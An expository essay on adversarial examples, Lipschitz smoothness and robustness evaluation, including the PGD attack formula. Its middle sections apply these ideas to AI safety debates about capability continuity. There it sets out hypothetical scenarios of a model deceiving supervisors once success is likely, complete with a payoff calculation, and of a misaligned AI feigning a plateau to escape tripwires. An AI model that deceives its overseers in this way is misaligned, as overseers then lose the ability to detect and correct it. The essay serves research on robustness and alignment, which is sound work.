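# Adversarial examples as evidence against the smoothness of learned functions

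## Learned functions, adversarial examples and three meanings of "smooth"

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, though a person would judge it unchanged. In the usual illustration, an image classifier labels a photograph correctly, someone changes the pixel values by an amount too small to see, and the classifier labels the new version an ostrich. Spammers had used a cruder version of this technique against email filters for years. It drew wide attention after 2013, when researchers at Google, New York University and elsewhere showed that it works on the neural networks that had just transformed image recognition.

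Neural networks learn through many small changes to their internal settings, and some people infer that they must also fail by small degrees, with a slightly unfamiliar input producing a slightly worse answer. Engineers call this graceful failure. Adversarial examples are the standard objection, because a tiny change to a familiar input produces a completely wrong answer. Both the argument and the objection depend on the word "smooth", which has at least three meanings in this setting, and much of the disagreement comes from confusing them.

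### The learned function and its two gradients

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights, written together as θ (theta). The input x is a list of numbers, such as the 784 brightnesses of a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels. The output f(θ, x) in a classifier is one score for each possible class, and the label is the class with the highest score. Once training ends and the weights are fixed, f depends only on x, and this map from inputs to outputs is the learned function.

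Training finds the weights by gradient descent. A loss function compares the scores with the correct label y and returns a number that is large when the scores are bad. The gradient of the loss with respect to θ is a list of slopes, one for each weight, that show how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. The training program moves every weight slightly against its slope, takes another batch of examples, and repeats.

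The chain rule of calculus gives those slopes. With the weights θ held fixed, the same computation gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the image x, which measures how fast the loss would rise if a given pixel became brighter. Training lowers the loss by moving through parameter space, the space of all possible settings of the weights. An attacker with access to the weights can use the same software to raise the loss by moving through input space, the space of all possible images.

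### The 2013 discovery

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) started from the expectation that a network should still give the correct class a high probability when a training image is changed very slightly, because a tiny perturbation does not turn one object into another. Researchers had mostly taken this for granted when they argued that deep networks generalise well even far from their training examples, such as to the same object seen from another angle.

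To test this, they searched for the smallest change r to an image x that would make the network give x + r a chosen wrong label l, with every pixel still between 0 and 1. Solving that exactly is hard, so they minimised c·‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l) instead. The first term penalises large changes, the second penalises scores that do not favour l, and the number c sets their relative weight. They tried different values of c until they found a small r that produced the wrong label. They did the minimisation with L-BFGS, a standard gradient-based optimiser that they had also used to train their digit-reading networks.

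The attack worked on every image they tried, in every network they studied, including small classifiers for MNIST (a collection of handwritten digits), the image classifier AlexNet, and a network of about a billion weights trained on unlabeled YouTube images. On AlexNet, the average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065 per pixel, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, and the network classified all their published examples as "ostrich". Even a linear digit classifier, trained with such a heavy penalty on large weights that it misread a fifth of the test digits, could be fooled, though this took a larger distortion of 0.14.

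The failures depend on the direction of a distortion as well as its size, and a random direction almost never causes one. One digit network with two hidden layers of 100 units misclassified 1.64 percent of ordinary test digits, but adversarial distortions averaging 0.058 per pixel reduced its accuracy on the training set to zero. Random noise almost twice that size caused no errors on the same set. When Szegedy and colleagues raised the noise until a person could hardly read the digits, 51 percent were still classified correctly.

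They also asked whether the failures are specific to one network or common to many. They split the MNIST training images into two halves, then trained two networks with different layouts on the first half and a third network on the second. Then they distorted test digits to fool one of the networks and tested all three on the distorted images.

| Test digits | Errors of the network attacked | Errors of a different layout, same half | Errors of the same layout, other half |
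|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest successful distortion (0.062) | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| The same distortion, amplified to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of size 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

Distortions of the smallest successful size rarely transfer to the network trained on different images. It makes 5.9 percent errors on them, against 2.4 percent under random noise of about the same size. When the distortions are slightly amplified, it misclassifies 43 percent of the digits. So these errors are not just accidents of one training run. Any explanation of adversarial examples has to account for why two networks with no training images in common learned functions that fail in overlapping directions.

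### Continuous, steep, curved

The abstract of the 2013 paper describes the learned maps as "fairly discontinuous to a significant extent". Taken literally, this is wrong about the scores. A function is continuous if it has no jumps, meaning that a small enough change in input keeps the change in output below any chosen size. Ordinary networks chain together continuous operations, such as multiplying by a matrix or replacing negative numbers with zero, and a chain of continuous operations is continuous. The label, however, does jump. Along a straight path from a photograph of a truck to its adversarial version, the truck score falls, the ostrich score rises, and the label switches where they cross. Any classifier with more than one label has such a jump somewhere, including a perfect one. The statistician Cosma Shalizi used a better phrase in *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks",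 and two other papers* (2014). He wrote that the classifier is not "perceptually continuous", meaning that differences a person cannot perceive make large differences to the output.

If a classifier's scores are continuous and the correct class leads by any margin at an image, it also leads throughout some ball around that image. This rules out Szegedy and colleagues' suggestion that adversarial inputs might resemble the rational numbers, vanishingly rare yet present arbitrarily close to every image. Likewise, each adversarial example whose wrong class leads outright has a ball of wrong answers around it. But continuity guarantees little robustness, because it allows functions as steep as 1,000,000·x and so puts no lower limit on the size of these balls.

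Steepness is the more useful notion, and measuring it requires a norm, which gives the size of a change. The Euclidean norm of a list of numbers is the square root of the sum of their squares, and the maximum norm is the largest absolute value in the list. The choice of norm affects both the measured size of a change and the form an attack takes. A digit distortion of 0.058 per pixel, spread over 784 pixels, has a Euclidean norm of 0.058 × √784, or about 1.6. An attack held to a small maximum norm may change every pixel slightly, whereas one held to a small sum of absolute values tends to change a few pixels a lot.

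The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input, over all pairs of inputs. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) describes the constant k as a bound on slope, meaning that changing the input by ε changes the output by at most k times ε. A function with a small constant therefore changes slowly everywhere. The constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants. Each layer's constant is at most the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch any vector, since replacing negative numbers with zero never moves two points further apart. Szegedy and colleagues used these bounds to try to explain the adversarial examples they had discovered. They computed bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for AlexNet's five convolutional layers, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for its three fully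 connected layers.

The product of these figures, ignoring normalisation layers, is about 793,000, so a change of 0.001 in the input could move the output by as much as 793. The output moves that far only if the direction that each layer stretches most is also the direction that the next layer stretches most, all the way up. Szegedy and colleagues noted that a small bound would rule out adversarial examples, but a large one does not prove that they exist. Shalizi found the account unpersuasive for the further reason that the Lipschitz constant describes the steepest place anywhere in input space, while the failures happen next to ordinary photographs.

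Some modern networks have no maximum slope. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) reviews the results for self-attention, the core operation of the transformer networks behind current language models. Self-attention is continuous everywhere but has no finite Lipschitz constant. Its slope has an upper limit within any bounded region, but that limit rises with the size of the input and the length of the sequence, so no single constant covers all inputs.

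Curvature is how fast a function's slope changes. A steep straight line such as 1000·x has no curvature, so it is smooth only in the sense that it never bends. A ripple like 0.001·sin(1000·x) bends sharply, although its slope never exceeds 1. In *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022) separate the two properties by dividing the size of the second derivative by the size of the gradient. Multiplying a function by 1000 then leaves the result almost unchanged. They wanted the measure to allow for models with low curvature and steep gradients, which, they note, are not robust. The most common building block of neural networks, the rectifier max(0, x), has a kink at zero where no second derivative exists, so a network made of rectifiers consists of flat pieces joined at creases. Srinivas and colleagues replaced the rectifier with a rounded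 version so that they would have a curvature to control.

Graceful failure depends on low steepness near the inputs a system encounters. Low curvature without low steepness can even help an attacker, because the function is then nearly linear and the gradient at the original input stays accurate as the attacker moves away from it.

### What a flip proves about slope

Whether a small change to an input can flip its label depends on the margin m, which is the gap between the scores of the chosen class and the runner-up, and on how fast the gap between the chosen class and any rival can close. If L is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of every such gap, then after a change of size d each gap is still at least m − L·d. So no change smaller than m/L can flip the label.

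The same reasoning works in reverse. If the classifier gives a different label to an input at distance r, then the gap between the old class's score and the new one's falls from at least m to zero or less along the straight path between the two inputs. The average slope along that path is therefore at least m/r in magnitude, and somewhere on the path the slope is at least that steep. For example, with a margin of 5 and a flip at distance 0.5, the average slope is at least 10 units of score per unit of input. A certificate of L = 4 for this classifier would guarantee that no change smaller than 5/4 = 1.25 could flip the label, so the flip at 0.5 would show that the certificate was wrong.

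The slope of 10 is meaningful only relative to the margin. Multiplying every score by 100 raises the margin to 500 and the slope to 1000, but the classifier still gives every input the same label as before. The ratio of margin to slope, which is a distance in input space, also stays the same. "This network is steep" therefore means that its scores change fast enough, relative to its margins, to flip labels within a short distance.

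Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, turned this into a guarantee for individual images, which met Shalizi's complaint. They use the steepest slope of the score gap inside a ball around the image, rather than the steepest slope anywhere. They compute m/L with that local slope, cap the result at the ball's radius (beyond which the local slope no longer applies), and choose the radius that gives the largest guaranteed distance. For linear classifiers, whose slope is the same everywhere, the guaranteed distance equals the distance to the nearest flip. In their experiments, the local bounds on the networks' slopes were up to eight times smaller than the global bounds.

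They focus on local smoothness because an ideal robust classifier would be nearly constant over large regions, with sharp transitions between classes. Its global Lipschitz constant would be large, but that would not be a flaw, because a classifier has to be steep somewhere to tell trucks from ostriches decisively. Adversarial examples reveal steepness in the wrong place, so close to ordinary pictures that the difference is invisible.

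Other papers state the guarantee with slightly different constants. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) defines L for the whole list of scores and requires a margin of √2 times L times the size of the change, because one score can fall while another rises. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) works with the gap directly, as above. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) uses the same ratio in a method for detecting adversarial inputs.

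The guarantee is safe but usually pessimistic, because it assumes the steepest slope along the whole path. The inference from a flip is certain and doesn't require knowing the network's insides, but it covers only one path, so it can't be used to tell how many of the directions leading away from the image are steep. The noise experiments of 2013 suggest that most are not.

### Searching for flips and counting them

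To compare networks, researchers fix a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change an attack may make, measured in a stated norm. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, a common budget is 8/255 in the maximum norm, which lets each colour value change by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Every result depends on this choice. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained a small network on pictures of clothing to withstand changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. Under attack, the network labelled 72.98 percent of test images correctly at that budget and 8.35 percent at twice that budget.

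Within the budget, the attacker looks for the change that raises the loss most. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made projected gradient descent the usual tool for this (the name is traditional, though the attack climbs). One step of it reads

x_new = Π( x_old + α · sign(∇ₓ loss(θ, x_old, y)) )

The sign of the gradient with respect to x shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel raises the loss, and α is the step size. The projection Π moves any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to the edge of the allowed range. The attacker starts from a random point within that range, takes perhaps 20 steps, restarts several times, and keeps the result that is worst for the model. The older fast gradient sign method takes a single step from the original image, with α = ε.

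This climb can stall on a local peak. Mądry and colleagues tested how much that matters by starting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, although the peaks were far apart. This is decent evidence that the method finds about the highest loss that any gradient-following search would find. They acknowledged that an isolated, much higher peak could still exist between the ones they found.

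Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. For ordinarily trained networks, it is typically zero. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78 percent accuracy on ordinary images and 0.0 percent at a budget of 8/255. Durgule's ordinarily trained clothing classifier fell from 91.61 percent accuracy to none correct out of 10,000, and most of its failures came at the first step of the climb.

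When measured robust accuracy is above zero, it is an upper bound on the true value, because a stronger attack may succeed on inputs where the attacks tried so far have failed. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed that this bound can be loose by running the same set of four attacks on 49 networks from published papers on defences. They got a lower figure than the papers had reported in all cases but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points in 13 cases, including 8 in which it exceeded 30.

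One cause is the arbitrary scale of scores. If a network's scores are very large, the computed probability of the correct class rounds to exactly 1, and the computed gradient of the loss rounds to exactly 0. The attack then has no gradient to follow, even though the network is no harder to fool. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 network with this problem. Its accuracy was 79.67 percent under an attack using the standard loss, but 40.22 percent under the full set of four attacks. Dividing the scores by a constant, which changes no label, made the standard attack's result much more accurate.

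The guarantee from margins and slopes, or any other proof that no flip exists within the budget, gives a lower bound on the true share of images that are safe. Attacks give an upper bound, and occasionally the two nearly meet. For one digit classifier in Croce and Hein's collection, its makers had proved that at least 93.32 percent of test images were safe at the stated budget, and 93.96 percent were still classified correctly after the four attacks. For most networks, only the upper bound is known with any precision, and it tends to fall as attacks improve. An entry near the top of RobustBench scored 75.28 percent on the leaderboard's standard attacks, but an attack adapted to its design lowered that to 73.10 percent.

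## The argument that networks trained by gradient descent fail gracefully

The case for graceful failure rests mostly on evidence about a network's weights. Trained networks often keep working after someone rearranges or damages their weights. Training also proceeds in tiny steps, so a dangerous ability should appear in a weak form before a strong one. Some people also cite the history of engineering, in which cars became safer gradually without anyone solving car safety once and for all.

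### Damage to the weights

In the 1980s, psychologists and computer scientists known as connectionists modelled thought with networks of simple units. McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton, in *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), described models in which a pattern of activity across many units, rather than any single unit, represents a hypothesis such as the identity of a word. If 1,000 units contribute about equally to a score, deleting ten lowers it by only about 1 percent. A textbook chapter also called *Parallel Distributed Processing* states as a general rule that interfering with units or connections causes "graceful degradation". Brains seemed to behave similarly. In 1929 the psychologist Karl Lashley reported that removing brain tissue weakened an animal's performance without erasing one particular skill. Bechtel (2002), in *Connectionism and the mind*, lists graceful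 degradation among the attractions of connectionism.

*My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (Quintin Pope, 2023) draws on newer evidence of this kind. It responds to a podcast interview in which Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, argued that AI was nearly certain to end humanity. Yudkowsky often compares making AI safe to rocketry and computer security, where one small flaw can make the whole system fail. In reply, Pope, an AI alignment researcher, lists things people do to neural networks that no rocket or cryptographic system would survive.

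The first is swapping neighbouring layers, which does little harm to a transformer. The second is arithmetic on weights. Someone takes a model with weights θ₀, trains one copy further on task A and another on task B, and records how far the weights moved in each case. These differences are called task vectors, and adding both of them to the original gives

θ_new = θ₀ + (θ_A − θ₀) + (θ_B − θ₀),

a model that is good at both tasks. Subtracting a task vector makes the model worse at that task. Pope's third example is stitching, in which people join parts of separately trained models without any retraining.

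Swapping a rocket's fuel tank with one of its fins, by contrast, would make the rocket fail instantly at best. In cryptography, the order of two steps can matter. A website protects stored passwords by adding random text, called a salt, and then scrambling the result. If it adds the salt after the scrambling, the salt is nearly useless. Pope concludes that machine learning is a strange domain and that intuitions from other fields are poor guides to it. This is a weaker claim than that networks fail gracefully, but his list is some of the best evidence anyone has offered for the stronger claim.

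*Of Non-Linearity and Commutativity in BERT* (2021) reports the layer-swapping experiment. BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018, whose base version has 12 layers. The experimenters trained it further to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. It was right 80.14 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. They then rearranged the layers and tested the model again without retraining it. They did the same to small convolutional networks, an older design for images, that read handwritten digits.

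| Network | Change | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | Swap two neighbouring layers | Falls by 2% on average |
| BERT | Swap layers 1 and 12 | Falls to 70% |
| BERT | Swap layers 1 and 11 | Falls to 62% |
| BERT | Replace all 12 layers with copies of one | Falls to chance |
| Digit network, plain | Swap two neighbouring layers | Falls from about 99% to chance |
| Digit network with skip connections | Swap two neighbouring layers | Hardly changes |

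They also held some of BERT's layers in place and shuffled the rest at random, 100 times for each number of fixed layers. Median accuracy dropped to chance only when three or fewer layers were fixed. With five or more fixed, fewer than 2,000 further weight updates restored some of the shuffled models to their original accuracy, whereas the original training had taken over a million.

The digit networks explain where this tolerance comes from. A skip connection carries a layer's input around the layer and adds it to the output, so the layer computes a correction g(x) and passes on x + g(x). Two such layers in a row produce

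x + g₁(x) + g₂(x + g₁(x)),

and in the opposite order they produce

x + g₂(x) + g₁(x + g₂(x)).

Both results contain the original x and one correction from each layer. They differ only because each correction depends slightly on whether the other has already been added. If neither layer is very sensitive to the other's correction, the order hardly matters. Without skip connections, the two results are g₂(g₁(x)) and g₁(g₂(x)), which may have nothing in common.

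Gradient descent trained both the plain digit network and the one with skip connections, so gradient descent alone can't explain the tolerance. The experimenters wanted to remove the skip connections from BERT itself, but BERT failed to train without them.

Studies of other models found the same, with some exceptions. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that deleting any transformer layer except the first barely worsened predictions. It also cites an earlier result that image networks survived the loss of a layer only if they had skip connections. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) tested four language models from the GPT-2 family and four from the Pythia family. The middle layers withstood deletion and swapping, but removing or moving the first layer was catastrophic. Swapping the last two layers was also catastrophic in Pythia.

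The effect of damage depends on its kind as well as its location. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024) describes "graceful degradation" when the middle layers run in a random order, but performance quickly fell to chance when copies of the middlemost layer replaced its neighbours. In *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks* (2025), reducing weights to two possible values barely affected the later layers of a language model but did much more harm in the early ones. Some newer designs are also more fragile. Looped models run the same block of layers several times, and *From Growing to Looping* (2026) reports that swapping blocks of two layers harmed a fully looped model much more than an ordinary one.

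Pope's comparison of networks with rockets is therefore somewhat unfair, because two neighbouring middle layers of a transformer, unlike a fuel tank and a fin, are the same kind of part and do similar work. Networks also have parts that nobody can safely move, such as the first layer of GPT-2. Still, a network with 12 layers can run most of them in the wrong order and do better than chance, which few machines designed by hand could do.

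### A clumsy manipulator before a skilled one

A different argument starts from the path that training takes. Ajeya Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures*, argued that the most straightforward way to build very powerful AI would probably lead to an AI takeover. This method trains one large model on many different tasks with human feedback. One of her worries was that the model might learn to do whatever earns the most reward, including deceiving the people who hand it out. A commenter under her post proposed a reason why gradient descent might never produce such a model:

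1. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, so training follows a nearly continuous path through parameter space.
2. Any capability, as measured by a benchmark or a set of tests, is a continuous function of the weights.
3. Manipulating people is a capability, so a model that manipulates people badly must appear before one that does it well.
4. Supervisors can catch the bad manipulator, and give it less reward than a model that doesn't manipulate anyone.
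5. Gradient descent won't move towards lower reward, so training never reaches the skilled manipulator.

The commenter called the second premise capability continuity and considered it approximately true of almost every task anyone had tried. Making the fourth premise true would take deliberate work by supervisors, such as setting traps or bringing in better-informed judges at random. The commenter thought virtually nobody was doing this in 2022.

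The second premise is false if read strictly. A score on a test of 1,000 questions can only move in jumps of 0.1 percentage points, because each answer is either right or wrong. The total looks smooth in practice because different answers change at different moments in training. When a task requires many correct steps in a row, even a smooth improvement can look sudden. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time will finish a task of 100 independent steps less than once in 30,000 attempts, but one that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will finish in more than a third of attempts.

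Another commenter accepted that capabilities might be mathematically continuous but did not find this reassuring if the slope suddenly becomes enormous. This commenter thought steep slopes were especially likely in models with a memory, which do much of their learning outside gradient descent. The first commenter agreed that nobody should bet the future on capabilities being continuous, but would still be very surprised if a single training step produced a large jump in ability.

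Another gap in the argument is the difference between what a model can do and what it does. If capability is continuous, then by the intermediate value theorem a model that goes from no skill at manipulation to great skill must pass through every level in between. This is the strongest part of the argument, but supervisors can't penalise a skill that a model never uses. A third commenter described a model that becomes persuasive through harmless work, such as correcting people's misunderstandings of science. Now and then it considers deceiving its supervisors but decides against it because they would probably notice.

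Suppose that a successful deception brings a model one unit more reward than honesty, and a failed one brings nine units less. If a deception works with probability p, its expected gain is p − 9(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 0.9. The model's chance of success could then rise from 0.5 to 0.89 without any attempts that could be punished, and its first attempts would usually succeed. The scenario assumes that the model pursues reward, and its author was unsure whether training produces such a model. But it shows how a continuous change in capability can produce an abrupt change in behaviour, just as an image classifier's label can flip while its scores change smoothly.

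### A step and a steep slope

Jan Kulveit (2022), in *Continuity Assumptions*, thinks that disagreements about continuity lie behind many other disagreements about AI safety. He contrasts two cliffs. One is a step function, which equals 0 up to some point and 1 after it. The other looks the same from a distance but is a very steep continuous slope.

If ability rises steeply but continuously, there will be systems of intermediate ability. They might be somewhat better than people in one field but still bad at planning a catastrophe, or inclined to deceive but not yet good at it. Researchers could study these systems, test safety methods on them and perhaps use them to help align their successors. Kulveit imagines a developer who runs tripwires, tests designed to reveal deception, throughout a model's training. With continuous progress, the model won't go from hopeless at deception to lethal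 in one training step, and the developer can slow down when the tripwire scores begin to rise quickly.

How much continuity helps depends on the slope. The curve 1/(1 + e^(−kt)), with t measured in training steps, is continuous for every positive k and rises from near 0 to near 1. The climb from 1 percent to 99 percent takes about 9.2/k steps. With k = 0.01 that is roughly 920 steps, so a developer who tests the model every 100 steps will see several versions in between. With k = 10 the climb takes less than one step, and even testing after every step may miss it. Continuity puts no limit on k, so reassurance would have to come from a bound on the slope, such as a small Lipschitz constant.

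Commenters on the post made the same point. One imagined a new training algorithm that takes a system from the level of a preschool child to superintelligence in 24 hours, and asked what use continuity would be then. Kulveit answered that the developers would still control the training run and, with sensible oversight, could stop it partway. Another commenter asked how they would know when to stop, since a misaligned AI might pretend to have levelled off at about human ability. A third thought that the distinction loses its practical value once change is faster than people can respond. Kulveit himself writes that "continuity does not imply safety". He claims that continuity gives people more chances to notice a problem, which seems right if they look often enough and their tests measure the right thing.

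In a 2021 conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky said that complicated systems often contain threshold functions as well as smooth ones, and that people imagine one smooth function only when they don't know the details. Ngo replied that AI's effects on the world should have few thresholds, because people will fill in for whatever AI can't yet do. Both were talking about the arrival of powerful AI, and neither general expectation settles how a particular network behaves. Anyone can test an image classifier directly by attacking it and measuring how far its inputs are from a change of label.

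### Good-enough alignment and the O-ring

In 2025 the same disagreement came up in reviews of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superintelligent AI with present methods would kill everyone. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, a question posted to an online forum that year, collects the reviewers' doubts ("foom" is slang for an AI that improves itself explosively). The computer scientist Boaz Barak thought the book assumed a sharp threshold between superintelligent AI and everything before it. The philosopher Will MacAskill saw no good argument for expecting highly discontinuous progress. He expected people to be able to use AI of roughly human ability to help align the next, slightly stronger generation.

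One participant in the discussion argued that alignment, like car safety, can be good enough without being perfect. Engineers make cars somewhat safer each year, and nobody treats car safety as either perfect or absent, as the participant said pessimists do with alignment. Pope had made a similar claim in 2023, writing that a technique that gives an AI good values 99 percent of the time is close to a full solution, since no adversary is searching for the remaining 1 percent.

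The comparison with cars assumes that someone survives a failure and can learn from it. A car crash harms the people involved, and engineers redesign the car. Another participant pointed out that an AI takeover might leave no second chance, and that if AI takes over after all the incremental progress, the progress was not good enough. MacAskill quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who agrees with Yudkowsky that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but disagrees that they can learn nothing from experiments and failures before it. This distinction is sensible, but it leaves open whether the earlier failures will resemble the critical one.

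A third participant offered a counterexample from engineering. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 because cold weather had stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of a booster rocket, and hot gas escaped through one of the joints. The participant said that an O-ring's job is close to binary, because either it holds the gas in or the rocket explodes, and that AI might have parts like that. The defender of good-enough alignment replied that a mere possibility isn't enough, because the book's conclusion requires such a discontinuity to be almost certain.

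That reply is fair but limited. One O-ring failure shows that an engineered system can fail suddenly, but not how common such failures will be in AI. The accident also isn't a clear exception to graceful failure, which means only that small departures from expected conditions cause small losses. It was far colder on the morning of the launch than at any previous launch. Engineers had also found scorched and eroded O-rings after earlier flights, so there had been partial failures of the kind Kulveit hopes for, and the launch went ahead anyway.

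Adversarial examples are a harder case for the optimists than Challenger, because the change that fools an image classifier is too small to see. At the Challenger launch, the change in conditions was large and anyone could have measured it with a thermometer.

### From weights to inputs

The experiments on damage compare f(θ, x) with f(θ + Δθ, x), where Δθ is a change to the weights, and average the result over ordinary test inputs. Capability continuity is also a claim about θ, namely that nearby weights give similar average scores. But whether a classifier fails gracefully in use depends on how far f(θ, x + Δx) is from f(θ, x), where Δx is a small change to the input.

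Getting from the first comparison to the second requires the extra premise that a function that changes gently when θ changes, or that survives damage to θ, also changes gently when x changes. Good-enough alignment depends on a similar premise whenever people take good behaviour on tested inputs as a guarantee for slightly different, untested ones. The argument about manipulators also depends on it, because a penalty in one situation is supposed to remove the same behaviour from all similar ones.

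Adversarial examples contradict only one premise of the argument, which is that if a network's behavior changes gradually with its weights θ, or tolerates damage to them, it will also change gradually with its input x. An attacker can make a network classify a truck as an ostrich by slightly changing the image, without altering any weights. This is compatible with everything Pope says about layers and task vectors, and with a training run in which every measured ability grew gradually.

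## Why gentle change in the weights does not guarantee gentle change across inputs

Even a network with a single weight can change gently with its weight and sharply with its input. One example is σ(kx), where x is a single number, k is the weight, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 1 as z goes from very negative to very positive. When k is 1000, raising it by 1 percent changes the output by at most about 0.0022 for any x. But moving x from −0.005 to 0.005 raises the output from about 0.007 to 0.993. If inputs normally lie between −1 and 1, that move covers half a percent of their range.

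Even halving the weight k never moves the output by more than about 0.15. If the network answers "yes" whenever its output is above 0.5, its answers depend only on whether x is above zero, so they are the same for every positive k. By the standards of the layer-swapping experiments, this network is extremely robust to changes in its weight.

By the chain rule, the slope in x is k·σ′(kx) and the slope in k is x·σ′(kx), where σ′ is the slope of the logistic curve. At x = 0, the slope in x is 250 and the slope in k is zero. Everywhere else, the slope in x is k/x times the slope in k, or about 670,000 times at x = 0.0015.

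### How the first layer links the two slopes

Large networks have the same structure at their entrance, because nearly all of them start by multiplying the input by a matrix of weights. Write W for that matrix, h = Wx for the product, and g for the gradient of the output with respect to h, which depends on all the later layers. The chain rule then gives

gradient with respect to W = g xᵀ

gradient with respect to x = Wᵀ g

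where the raised T means that rows and columns swap places. The size of the first gradient is exactly ‖g‖·‖x‖. The size of the second is at most ‖W‖·‖g‖, where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch any vector. Eliminating g leaves

input slope ≤ (‖W‖ / ‖x‖) × weight slope.

If a network's output changes gently as its first-layer weights change, it also changes gently as the input changes, provided that those weights are moderate and the input isn't tiny. In σ(kx), the slope with respect to x is k/x times the slope with respect to k, and the steep part of the curve lies exactly where x is tiny.

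*On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* (Ma and Ying, 2021) uses this inequality in a two-part argument that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual form of gradient descent with random batches of examples, favours gentle functions.

Suppose the network fits every training example exactly, and the loss on each example is ½(f − y)², where f is the network's output and y is the target. The curvature of this loss in any one weight is the squared slope of f in that weight, plus (f − y) times the second derivative of f in that weight. At an exact fit f − y is zero, so only the squared slope remains. At a flat minimum, where the loss rises slowly as the weights change, the network's outputs on the training examples therefore barely respond to the weights.

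The second part explains why SGD ends up in flat minima. In the simplest case, there is one weight, one training example and a learning rate η, which sets the size of the steps. If the slope of f with respect to the weight is a, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηa². When a² is greater than 2/η, the weight overshoots by more each time and never settles. With η = 0.1, SGD can settle only where a² is at most 20. Ma and Ying extended this analysis to many weights and random batches, then used the first-layer inequality to turn limits on the weight slopes into limits on the input slopes.

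Their experiments support the link. They trained a small network on pictures of clothing and a larger one on CIFAR-10, with many combinations of learning rate and batch size. The typical weight slope and the typical input slope rose and fell together, and large learning rates and small batches made both smaller. In the clothing network, ‖W‖ grew from 1.03 to 2.26 over the first 20,000 steps and then hardly changed, so the ratio in the inequality stayed moderate. This is fair evidence for the optimists, because it gives a mechanism by which training with practical step sizes pushes a network towards gentler functions.

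The trouble is how far the guarantee reaches. Flatness at an exact fit limits slopes only at the training inputs themselves. To go further, Ma and Ying trade a change in the input for a change in W. If x* is a training input and x is a nearby input, then the matrix

W + W(x − x*)x*ᵀ / ‖x*‖²

does to x* exactly what W does to x. It differs from W by at most ‖W‖·‖x − x*‖/‖x*‖. If the weight slope at x* stays small for all weights within a distance δ of the trained ones, then the input slope stays small for all inputs within δ·‖x*‖/‖W‖ of x*. Beyond that distance the theorem gives no guarantee, and the size of δ is an assumption about the network.

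The one-weight network shows how the output can change sharply outside this region. Suppose it has two training examples, x = −1 with label 0 and x = 1 with label 1. At k = 1000 it fits both almost perfectly, and the loss is almost completely flat around that value of k. The output's slope in x is practically zero at both training points and most of the way between them, and the output changes from near 0 to near 1 in a narrow strip around x = 0. This sharp change does no harm here because the strip is far from both examples.

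Adversarial examples, however, lie close to training images, where the guarantee might still apply. The guarantee is too loose to rule them out. For a digit network with 100,000 weights and a learning rate of 0.1, the simplest version of the stability condition allows a typical weight slope of √(2 × 100,000 / 0.1), or about 1,400. A handwritten digit has a Euclidean norm of about 9, so with ‖W‖ = 2.3 the input slope could be as high as 1,400 × 2.3/9, or about 360. The distortions that fooled one digit network in 2013 had a norm of about 1.6. Over that distance, a slope of only 0.6 is enough to take a score from 0 to 1. Ma and Ying also have versions of the bound that depend less on the number of weights, but these gain a factor of √d, where d is the number of pixels, when converted to ordinary distances.

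### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a theorem that counts more directly against the inference. It assumes smoothness in the weights and concludes that, unless the network is very large, its function must be steep in the inputs. The theorem has three assumptions:

1. The model has p weights, none of them astronomically large, and a small change in the weights changes the output only slightly at every input. In other words, the map from weights to functions has a finite Lipschitz constant.
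2. The inputs are lists of d numbers whose distribution satisfies isoperimetry. This means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant is close to its average on almost all inputs.
3. The labels contain some randomness, and the model fits its n training examples more closely than that randomness should allow. It has memorised some of the noise.

Isoperimetry holds for high-dimensional Gaussian distributions and for points spread evenly over a sphere, among other cases. If a function has Lipschitz constant L, the chance that its value on a random input differs from its average by t or more is at most 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), where d is the input dimension and c depends on the distribution. With d = 784 and L = c = 1, the value differs from the average by 0.2 or more on at most about one in three million inputs.

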